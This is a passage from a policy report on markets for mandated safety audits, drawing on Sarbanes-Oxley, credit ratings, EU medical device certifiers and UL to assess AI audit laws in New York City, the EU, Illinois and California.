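Accounting firms therefore gained a new compulsory service and lost some consulting work. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) measures the rule's effect by comparing companies just above and just below a size threshold. Companies with at least $75 million in publicly held shares had to comply from late 2004, while smaller ones could wait. Companies close to the threshold should otherwise be similar, so a sudden difference between the two groups is probably due to the rule.

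Some companies could keep their share value just under $75 million to avoid the rule, which would spoil the comparison. Iliev therefore used their values from 2002, before anyone knew what the threshold would be. The rule roughly doubled audit fees for companies near the threshold. It also led them to report profits more cautiously and rely less on the accounting estimates that managers can adjust to make results look better. On balance, however, complying reduced the market value of these small companies.

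That result applies to small companies in the first years of the rule, when the work was new and costs were highest. Regulators simplified the audits in 2007. Share prices also leave out some of the benefit, such as greater confidence in the stock market as a whole. So the study shows that the audits changed the accounts and that the owners of small companies lost more than they gained, but not whether society benefited.

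Congress and the regulators later exempted more companies from the auditor's opinion, though managers must still write their own reports. In 2010 Congress made the exemption for companies below $75 million permanent. A 2012 law exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, exempted more companies with revenue under $100 million.

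*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them failed to disclose weak controls. The paper estimates that weaknesses left uncorrected cost these companies $719 million in earnings, and that share prices were slow to reflect a further $935 million fall in value. The last two figures are less reliable than the audit fees because they depend on a statistical guess about which companies had undisclosed weaknesses.

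An exemption can also change how companies behave. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies below the exemption threshold invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, apparently to stay small. AI laws that apply only above a certain revenue could have a similar effect on companies near the threshold, although a developer that is growing tenfold is unlikely to limit its growth to avoid paying for an audit.

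### Who audits the auditors?

Sarbanes-Oxley also created a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect audit firms, which had previously reviewed one another. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. A levy on listed companies and securities brokers funds the board. An auditor still depends on its client for income, but the board's inspectors do not. Illinois could copy this arrangement without changing who pays the AI auditor.

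The best evidence that inspections help comes from other countries. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. Auditors exposed to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in controls. Their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that blocked inspections may have had weaker auditing for other reasons, so inspections may not explain all of the difference.

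Inspections and other new duties also drove small auditors away. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) reports that more than 600 left the market for listed companies after the Act. The auditors that left did lower-quality work on average than those that stayed, and their clients generally moved to better auditors. The surviving firms may also have gained from having fewer rivals.

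In 2023, the board still found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Even so, these firms are experienced and apply detailed standards that took decades to develop. AI auditors will apply newer standards to systems that change every few months, and will probably do worse at first.

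### Sales, compliance and reduced harm

A required service can succeed in three ways: vendors sell it, buyers comply with the rule, and the harm that prompted the rule falls. The four sectors show that each of the first two can happen without the next.

| Required or subsidised service | Sales | Compliance | Reduced harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging devices | About $1 billion a year, by official forecast | Hours violations fell sharply, though some devices allegedly hid them | Small companies' crashes did not fall in the first nine months |
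| Emissions tests | Guaranteed by law | Some stations passed cars that should have failed | Smaller than the pass rates suggest |
| Electronic health records | Rose quickly, partly because hospitals bought earlier than planned | Most hospitals adopted, but one large vendor allegedly cheated on certification | Little early benefit, with signs of fewer deaths later |
| Audits of internal controls | Fees roughly doubled for companies near the threshold | Accounts became more cautious | Effect on major fraud unknown |

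The gap between sales of a required service and actual compliance is largely due to poor inspection. Surprise re-checks, secret test questions and a publicly controlled inspector can narrow it for both garages and AI auditors.

It is harder to ensure that compliance reduces harm, because that depends on whether the rule targets the right behaviour. The logging devices measured hours, but speeding and following too closely also cause crashes. The Illinois audit could have the same flaw if a developer's own safety framework overlooks the main danger. Better auditors would not fix this, because they would only make the reports on that framework more accurate.

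Researchers can also measure sales much sooner than harm. Trucking produces enough crashes for a study within a year, but catastrophes caused by frontier models would be too rare for such a study. An AI regulator will therefore need intermediate measures, such as how many dangerous flaws a second team finds after an audit and how many the developer fixes before release. Collecting these figures before the duty begins would also help, because Scott, Balthrop and Miller could judge the logging rule only by comparing what happened afterwards with the year before.

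## Case histories: credit ratings, medical devices and electrical safety

Credit rating agencies, European certifiers of medical devices and the American testing company UL have sold safety checks for decades, so their histories show how such a business changes once the law depends on it. These sellers correspond to assurance providers, and the bond issuers and manufacturers they check correspond to AI developers.

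### Credit ratings: how rules guaranteed demand

A credit rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will repay a bond, usually on a scale from AAA down to D. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) dates the business to 1909, when John Moody published a manual of railway bond ratings and sold it to investors. Investors were not required to buy it, but they evidently found the ratings useful, since three rivals had entered the business by 1924.

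American regulators then made ratings compulsory in stages. From 1936, banks could buy only bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as investment grade, meaning relatively safe. State insurance regulators and federal pension rules later relied on ratings too. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted securities firms to hold more capital against riskier bonds, so it had to specify whose ratings counted. It created a category of approved agencies and immediately admitted Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

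The SEC admitted only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers brought the total back to the original three by the end of 2000. White thinks the bank regulators of the 1930s were saving themselves the work of judging bonds. If so, an industry can gain the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler described without lobbying for it. Like the rules on credit ratings, the draft federal bill on AI audits would both require the purchase of a service and restrict its sale to licensed providers.

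Around 1970 the agencies stopped charging investors and began charging the companies and governments that issued the bonds. White suggests they switched because cheap photocopying let investors share the manuals, and because issuers now needed ratings before banks and insurers could buy their bonds. When the *New York Times* asked an S&P vice president in 1968 whether the new fees might create a conflict of interest, the vice president said they would not.

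Charging investors for ratings again would not be a simple fix. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows that investor payment is efficient only if agencies can stop investors from using ratings they haven't paid for. Otherwise the agencies produce too little information. If a developer's customers paid for an AI audit, the same problem would arise for published results, since anyone could read them for free.

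### The mortgage ratings

White finds no noticeable case of an agency giving in to an issuer's pressure during the first three decades when issuers paid for ratings. Mortgage securities put more strain on this arrangement. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell the right to the repayments in layers, with the junior layers taking the first losses. If the junior layers of a $100 million pool were worth $10 million, investors in the senior layer lost nothing until the pool's losses passed $10 million. An agency that expected small losses could therefore rate more of the pool AAA, which made the pool more valuable to the bank.

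A bank selling mortgage securities could also avoid a bad rating by going to another agency, because an agency needed the bank's own data to rate them. Companies issuing public corporate bonds did not have this option, since Moody's and S&P rated nearly every such bond whether or not the issuer paid.

By June 2009, S&P had downgraded 63% of the simpler mortgage securities from 2005 to 2007 that had started at AAA, and 52% had fallen below investment grade. Of the more complex products built from such securities, 90% had been downgraded and 80% had fallen below investment grade. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that a Senate panel had concluded that the sudden mass downgrades were "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis". One agency replied, in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, that its downgrades reflected the collapse in credit quality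 and did not cause it.

Leniency towards paying clients explains only part of the failure. Nearly everyone in the housing market believed that prices would keep rising, and White thinks this would have produced optimistic ratings even without it. But White also cites several statistical studies showing that issuers shopped for better ratings and got them. The agencies were also overstretched. *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reports that staffing at two of them had not kept pace with the number of deals. According to HousingWire, the SEC found that none of the agencies it examined had comprehensive written procedures for rating these products.

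The ratings did more harm because people trusted them. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies. Critics of weak AI audits fear that the audits will give the same false assurance.

The agencies' business recovered quickly. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to about $2.3 billion in 2007 and $2.8 billion in 2012. The US government sued S&P in 2013, and S&P settled with the government and several states for $1.375 billion in 2015. Moody's settled similar claims for about $864 million in 2017, before the federal government had sued. But investors still needed ratings and had few other places to get them.

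### More competition made ratings worse

Before and after the crisis, many policymakers thought more competition would improve credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this idea on corporate bonds. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could see whether ratings from Moody's and S&P changed more where competition from Fitch had grown more.

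Where Fitch grew, the other two agencies' ratings moved closer to AAA, became less informative about the value of bonds and predicted defaults less well. In one calculation, when competition was weak, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely when competition was strong.

Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which suggests that the pattern did not arise because defaults in those industries were harder to predict. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt.

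Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that a good reputation is worth protecting only if it will earn money later. Suppose an agency expects $10 million a year for ten years if investors continue to trust it. It has little reason to risk that income for a one-off gain of $20 million. If competition cuts the expected income to $1 million a year, the one-off gain is more tempting. On this view, customers who pay for assurance providers' high profits are partly paying for honesty. High profits are not enough by themselves, however, since the agencies were growing rapidly when they misjudged mortgages.

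Becker and Milbourn's study leaves out mortgage securities, where Fitch was already well established. It also mentions a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips of the ratings given to insurance companies, in which a second agency's arrival improved the information. Competition probably does more good when the people who rely on a rating choose who provides it. White wants regulators to stop requiring ratings and let more firms compete to advise investors. He points out that professionals manage most bond holdings and should be able to judge the advice. Few of the people whom a frontier model could harm are able to judge advice about its safety.

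### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed and left alone

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations and created an office at the SEC to examine every approved rating agency once a year, but it did not change who pays for ratings.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal that a public board should choose the credit rating agency for each new mortgage security or similar product. The proposal resembled the assignment of auditors in Gujarat. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in December 2012 but has never introduced such a system.

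The Act also made it easier to sue rating agencies over ratings that appeared in official sales documents. The agencies then refused to let issuers print the ratings there. Another SEC rule required issuers of asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by car loans, to print them, so new public sales of these securities stalled in July 2010. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce the printing rule, and it later extended this relief indefinitely. If only two or three auditors were qualified to assess frontier models, they could similarly refuse work that carried too much liability, and a regulator might have to relax its requirements.

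Demand for ratings continued after the order to remove them. The Progressive Policy Institute noted that the Federal Reserve again relied on the approved agencies in its rules for an emergency programme to buy corporate bonds during the pandemic. Shortly before the pandemic, two SEC advisory committees were still examining the issuer-pays model.

### Medical devices: a certificate and a fraud

A manufacturer cannot sell a medical device in the European Union without a CE mark. For riskier devices, it must first get a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has authorised to assess devices. The manufacturer can choose a notified body in any member state and pays its fees. The EU's AI Act adopts this system for some high-risk AI.

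Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the large German company TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone but filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures.

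TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records, which might have revealed purchases of the wrong gel, and never had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

A public inspector, the US Food and Drug Administration, had visited the factory as early as 2000 to check PIP's saline implants and had sent the company a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults.

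The criminal court treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud, though it is natural to suspect that PIP's payments made the certifier lenient. The rules also required little of TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had to make surprise visits, examine business records or test devices only if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

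The Court of Justice left compensation to national law, and national courts disagreed:

- Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim for €40,000 in 2017. In 2020 it accepted that a notified body can, in principle, owe damages to patients.
- In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021.

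The Paris ruling came 11 years after the fraud was exposed. An AI auditor may not worry much about a judgment that far away when deciding how carefully to work. A law that stated the auditor's duties in advance would help. Illinois gives auditors a right to the material they need, which is weaker than a duty to examine it.

Other evidence suggests that the problem went beyond PIP. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant modelled on one that had been withdrawn as dangerous. They found certifiers willing to help get the implant approved.

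### A requirement that outran supply

The EU passed a much stricter regulation in 2017. It required manufacturers to provide better clinical evidence and notified bodies to carry out surprise inspections. Every notified body had to apply for authorisation again, and manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale.

The number of notified bodies had already fallen from about 80 in the early 2010s to fewer than 60. Only about 20 were authorised under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021, and 36 were authorised by the end of 2022. These bodies had received 8,120 applications by October 2022 but had issued only 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024. Nearly 23,000 old certificates were due to expire between 2022 and May 2024.

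Some old certificates did not need replacing, because manufacturers were dropping products or combining certificates. Hospitals still risked losing devices they had used safely for years, so the EU postponed the deadlines.

| Deadline | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| New regulation takes effect | May 2020 | May 2021 |
| Old certificates expire for most implants and other highest-risk devices | May 2024 | December 2027 |
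| Old certificates expire for other devices | May 2024 | December 2028 |

The first delay was a response to the pandemic, but the others were mainly due to the shortage of notified bodies. Manufacturers had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 to get the extra time. Many devices can therefore stay on sale under the old rules for more than a decade after lawmakers decided those rules were too weak.

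A forecaster in 2017 could have correctly predicted strong demand for medical device certification and still overestimated revenue, because notified bodies can't earn fees for certificates they lack the staff to issue. Revenue forecasts for AI audits also need to account for the supply of auditors. Illinois has an advantage because its law covers only a few large developers, while the EU had to recertify thousands of products. But people who can test a frontier model are harder to find than people who can inspect a syringe factory.

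### Electrical safety: insurers who paid for fires

Electric lighting was new in the 1890s, and bad wiring burned down buildings. Fire insurers, also known as underwriters, paid for the damage. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, persuaded insurers' associations in Chicago to fund a small testing laboratory in 1894. It became Underwriters Laboratories, now called UL.

Insurers can calculate what such tests are worth to them. Suppose a faulty lamp adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of fire in each of 2,000 insured shops, and the average fire costs $50,000. The lamp then adds $100,000 a year to insurers' expected claims, so a $5,000 test that keeps it out of the shops is well worth paying for. If the test wrongly approves the lamp, insurers pay for the test and still face the extra claims.

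A single insurer might have hesitated to pay for the tests, since its competitors would also benefit from the results. The associations solved this by sharing the cost, without government involvement. Those who paid for the tests also lost money if the results were wrong.

Demand for approval then grew, though the law rarely required it directly. Insurers could charge more for a building with untested equipment or refuse to cover it, so builders wanted approved products and manufacturers wanted approval. By the late 1910s, manufacturers' fees covered UL's costs and the insurers could stop subsidising it. UL had therefore moved to a developer-pays model, as the rating agencies later did. It had more protection against lenient work than they did, because fires were frequent enough to expose a bad approval and insurers were still watching. UL also makes unannounced visits to factories that use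 its mark.

Building codes later made testing close to compulsory. The first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, and states and cities gradually wrote it into law. The code now requires many products to be "listed", meaning a suitable laboratory has tested them and continues to check their production. No general federal law requires a UL mark on household toasters, but many shops won't stock a toaster without a recognised safety mark.

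Federal workplace rules from the 1970s went further and named UL and one other laboratory as approved testers. A competitor sued, and in 1988 the government set up a system for other laboratories to qualify. About 20 have since qualified. The SEC, by contrast, had added few rating agencies to its list.

UL has also been deceived. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a large maker of circuit breakers, disclosed that the company had obtained UL approvals improperly. Millions of its breakers were already in American homes.

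UL's commercial arm listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024 and had revenue of nearly $2.9 billion that year. Safety testing can become a profitable industry, though UL took more than a century to reach that size and now sells many other services. Its early history is more relevant to common, insurable AI harms, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information, than to rare catastrophes, where insurers would have few past claims to base prices on.

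### Nine auditing regimes compared

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often certification fails. PIP is famous because of the fraud, while the thousands of devices that notified bodies checked properly get little attention. Success stories have the opposite bias, since UL survived and weaker laboratories may have been forgotten.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, avoid some of this bias by choosing cases by sector. They began with critical infrastructure, picked sectors with many new patents and took a typical product or security system from each. This gave them eight American regimes and one European one:

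- safety certification of aircraft
- approval of medical software
- approval of radio devices
- audits of company accounts
- oversight of credit ratings
- cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors (three regimes)
- audits of large online platforms, in the EU

They scored each regime on several features and compared the scores with how much of the auditing public bodies did.

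| Feature | How Stein and colleagues measured it | Auditor it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to outsiders | The UK government's register of national risks | Public |
| Poorly understood risk | Length of technical standards and share still in draft | Public |
| Claims that are costly to verify | How invasive the tests are | Public |
| Sensitive information | Official secrecy rules | Public |
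| A few large companies | A standard index of market concentration | Public, because there are few audits to do |
| Many companies and routine tests | Size and concentration of the market | Private |

In aviation, which scores high on several of these features, public officials help to design the audits, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private laboratories collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the laboratories. This mixed system suits large markets with well-understood tests.

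Stein and colleagues recommend dividing AI audits in a similar way. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would run the most sensitive tests, especially those that examine a model's inner workings or look for dangerous knowledge about weapons. Private firms under public supervision would check developers' management and most of their security, and run standard tests that need only a model's answers. These firms would have a smaller market than if they did every audit, since government staff would do much of the most specialised work.

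Stein and colleagues' estimate of how many public staff auditing AI would need depends heavily on which industry AI resembles. They scaled each regime's staffing to an American generative AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. This would require 600 to 900 people at the staffing rate of aviation, 1,250 to 2,000 at the rate of nuclear cybersecurity, and fewer than 30 at the rate of credit ratings. They call these figures rough and note that revenue may not track the number of audits.

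The comparison also describes who audits each industry without measuring how well the audits work. Aviation is one of its main examples of strong public involvement, yet American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees. The scores can also mislead. Stein and colleagues judged finance's potential harm to outsiders by the risk of a technical failure at a large retail bank, so credit ratings scored low, although bad ratings had contributed to a worldwide financial crisis 16 years earlier.

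## What AI laws and agreements have required so far, and what was bought

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to buy audits of their AI hiring tools since July 2023, making it the oldest test of a mandated safety service for AI. The buyers are businesses that use AI, and the sellers are assurance providers. Most newer laws put the duty on AI developers instead, and few of those duties have taken effect.

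### New York City: bias audits of hiring tools

The law covers software that substantially helps an employer or employment agency decide whom to hire or promote. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such a tool only if it has had the tool audited for bias within the past year, published information about the audit and notified candidates.

The auditor must be independent and calculate an impact ratio for each race and gender. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines this ratio as the rate at which the tool selects people in one group, divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, although it may face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination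 law.

The audit compares only results for different groups, so an app that judged everyone equally badly could still have a perfect impact ratio. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions an AI interview app that gave a reporter 6 out of 9 for competence in English after the reporter answered every question in German. The city's rules also let auditors decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

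Few employers published audits or notices. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black found audit results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates.

The law's wording explains much of this, because it lets employers decide whether they are covered. A company whose recruiters look at every application can claim that its software doesn't "substantially" assist them, and outsiders can't check. An employer with no posted audit may therefore be breaking the law, may have decided that it is exempt, or may not use such a tool.

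The number of posted audits is also an imperfect measure of sales. Some employers may have bought an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Employers hiding bad results could explain this, but so could fair tools. On the other hand, the city lets employers that use the same tool share an audit in some cases, so 18 posted audits could represent fewer than 18 sales.

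An employer that ignores the law risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool on 250 working days could therefore cost about $374,000. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that cared only about money would buy one when it thought the chance of paying the full fine was more than about 5%.

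The real chance was probably much lower. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the faults. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article for businesses, the city received only two complaints in those two years. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17.

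The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so audit sales may yet rise. Until now, employers could refuse to buy an audit because they judged for themselves whether they needed one and the city rarely checked, so they have not been captive buyers in the economic sense.

### The European Union: which systems need an outside assessment

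The EU's AI Act also covers hiring tools, which it classes as high-risk. But it puts the main duties on the company that develops the tool and lets that company assess its own work. The Act requires an outside assessment for only some high-risk systems, usually by a notified body, the kind of private certifier that inspects medical devices.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Original date | New date |
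|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, lending, education and most other listed uses | The developer | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition in public places | The developer, if it has fully applied official technical standards; otherwise a notified body | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Safety components of products that already need outside assessment, such as lifts | A notified body, as part of the product's usual assessment | August 2027 | August 2028 |

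A developer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Most developers covered by the rules don't have to hire an assessor, though they may still pay for advice or compliance software, which the Act doesn't require. If police face recognition needs an outside assessment, a public authority carries it out, so private assessors get no work from it.

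The rule on biometric systems requires developers to use a notified body until technical standards exist, and European standards bodies were slow to write them. Once the standards are ready, a developer can follow them and assess itself. Delaying the rule gives the standards bodies more time to finish, so it may reduce the number of outside assessments as well as postpone them.

The new dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due to begin. A seller that wanted to be ready in August had to hire staff before it knew for certain the date would move.

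Suppose a certifier hired ten specialists for the original deadline at a total cost of €1.2 million a year. If they have no other work, the 16-month delay costs the certifier €1.6 million. If it expected a profit of €400,000 a year from AI assessments, it needs four years of those profits to recover the loss. A large certifier can move the specialists to other work in the meantime, but a start-up may run out of money.

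Some of the lost sales will not be recovered, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless the developer later significantly changes their design. For example, a face recognition system launched in early 2027 would have needed an assessment under the old timetable but may not under the new one.

A delay also makes the next deadline less believable. Certifiers that lost money in 2026 have reason to wait until late 2027 before hiring again, and there may then be too few of them. The EU has already postponed its medical device rules because of a shortage of certifiers, and postponing the AI rules could help cause another shortage.

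A different part of the Act covers frontier developers, the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It requires them to test their models but lets them do the testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 asks developers that sign it to use independent evaluators as well, with some exceptions, including one for developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

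Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has produced clearer evidence of purchases. It requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, and large accounting firms did most of the audits. The audits cover far more than AI, but they include the systems that recommend posts and videos.

Two differences from New York probably explain the better compliance. The European Commission names the platforms that the law covers, so a platform can't decide for itself that it is exempt. And the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue, or $6 billion for a company with revenue of $100 billion, which is far more than an audit costs.

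### Illinois: the first audit mandate for frontier developers

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 according to Levi and colleagues, or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins.

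The audit duty applies to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York have laws with the same thresholds and many of the same duties, but they do not require an audit, only a description of how the developer uses outside assessors.

In Illinois, the duties to follow a published safety framework and to have an audit both begin on 1 January 2028. A developer must hire an auditor every year, but the General Assembly set no date by which the auditor must finish, so a developer could sign a contract in December 2028 and publish the first report in 2029. A company that first meets the thresholds after October 2027 has 90 days before the duty applies.

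Sales could also start sooner. Latham & Watkins advises developers to look for auditors now, because few are qualified. It suggests considering cybersecurity auditors that could learn about frontier models by 2028. A developer that fears a shortage might pay such a firm for a trial audit in 2027.

Illinois should find it much easier than New York City to tell who has complied. From January 2027, each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which publishes a list of those that have filed. Each must later post its audit report on its website. Anyone can compare the reports with the list, which will be short. A developer that doesn't file owes up to $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, in addition to any other penalty.

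The main penalties are at most $3 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them, so members of the public can't enforce the audit duty in court.

The law also gives developers a reason to want a mild report. A developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, and the auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. A thorough auditor could therefore supply the evidence for a case against the developer paying for the audit.

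A federal rule could replace the Illinois audit. If the state agency decides that a federal law or guidance document is at least as strict, a developer can choose to follow that instead. The federal rule must also require independent audits, so developers would still need auditors. But different auditors could get the work, because the federal government might accept only those with a federal licence.

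### California: how a certificate lost its legal force

California legislators have repeatedly proposed mandatory AI audits and then dropped them. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, would have required annual audits, and an early version of another 2025 bill, on companion chatbots, would have required "regular" ones. Both bills became law without the requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in the state by July 2026. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may conduct an audit and what standards auditors must apply.

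Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that begin to fill that gap. SB 813 covers the designation of IVOs, and AB 1405 covers the registration of auditors. The original version of SB 813 was quite different.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would judge AI systems | What a developer would gain |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Private certifiers designated by the attorney general | A defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage |
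| January to August 2026 | Auditors and IVOs, under a new state commission | A finding that its system met the commission's standards |
| As signed in September 2026 | IVOs designated by a state agency | Evidence that a court may consider |

The first version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to buy certification. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a developer could defend itself in court by showing that its system was certified at the time of the injury, unless it had caused the harm intentionally. If a developer expected to pay $10 million a year in such claims and the certificate blocked nine-tenths of that amount, the certificate would be worth $9 million a year to the developer, even if the certifier's work prevented no accidents.

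The committee warned that protection from lawsuits gives companies less reason to be careful. If the certifier did poor work, the bill could have made certification profitable and AI more dangerous. The safeguards were also weak, because applicants would have audited their own independence from the AI industry and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. The attorney general could have removed a certifier whose certified system caused significant harm, but only after the harm had occurred.

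The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) records that by January 2026 the bill called for a state commission on AI standards. In the version the Assembly committee considered in July, the commission had seven members and would write two sets of standards. The lower set covered compliance with state law. The higher set was for systems that went well beyond what the law required, and only independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have assessed those systems.

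Legislators removed the commission and its standards on 24 August, according to a letter from the software industry's Business Software Alliance (2026). Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028, and no company has to hire an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the scheme voluntary. The requirements in these two laws apply to auditors, and neither law obliges a developer to buy an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements".

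Only one sentence of the legal protection remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance objects that the law doesn't say who identifies these standards. It also fears that companies will feel obliged to buy audits defensively.

That pressure is probably much weaker than the original incentive. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of facing a $100 million lawsuit, and an audit improves its chance of winning by ten percentage points. The audit then saves it an average of $500,000 a year. That would pay for a small audit but not the $4 million one in the earlier example. The victims' lawyers could also use a critical audit report against the developer.

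### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 regulates the sellers of audits directly. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. "State law" presumably means California law, so an auditor who checks compliance only with the Illinois act would not have to register.

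Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in the same subject at the client during the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the final law bans this only during the audit. An auditor can therefore give a client a favourable report and start working for it immediately afterwards, as long as they did not discuss the job during the audit.

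Auditors don't have to take an examination to join the register. They supply a description of their services and methods, and any certificates they hold. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from the law's rules on independence, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

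The fees might keep out more sellers than the entry rules do. The law lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. If 100 auditors registered and shared that cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. An accounting firm could easily afford that, but a three-person start-up might stay out of California. The final scheme may be cheaper to run, and the state could pay part of the cost.

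### Virginia and the federal government

Virginia's HB 797 doesn't require anyone to buy an audit either. It directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend a law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027 and says Virginia could attract new auditing companies. A licence would let those companies sell audits but wouldn't guarantee them customers.

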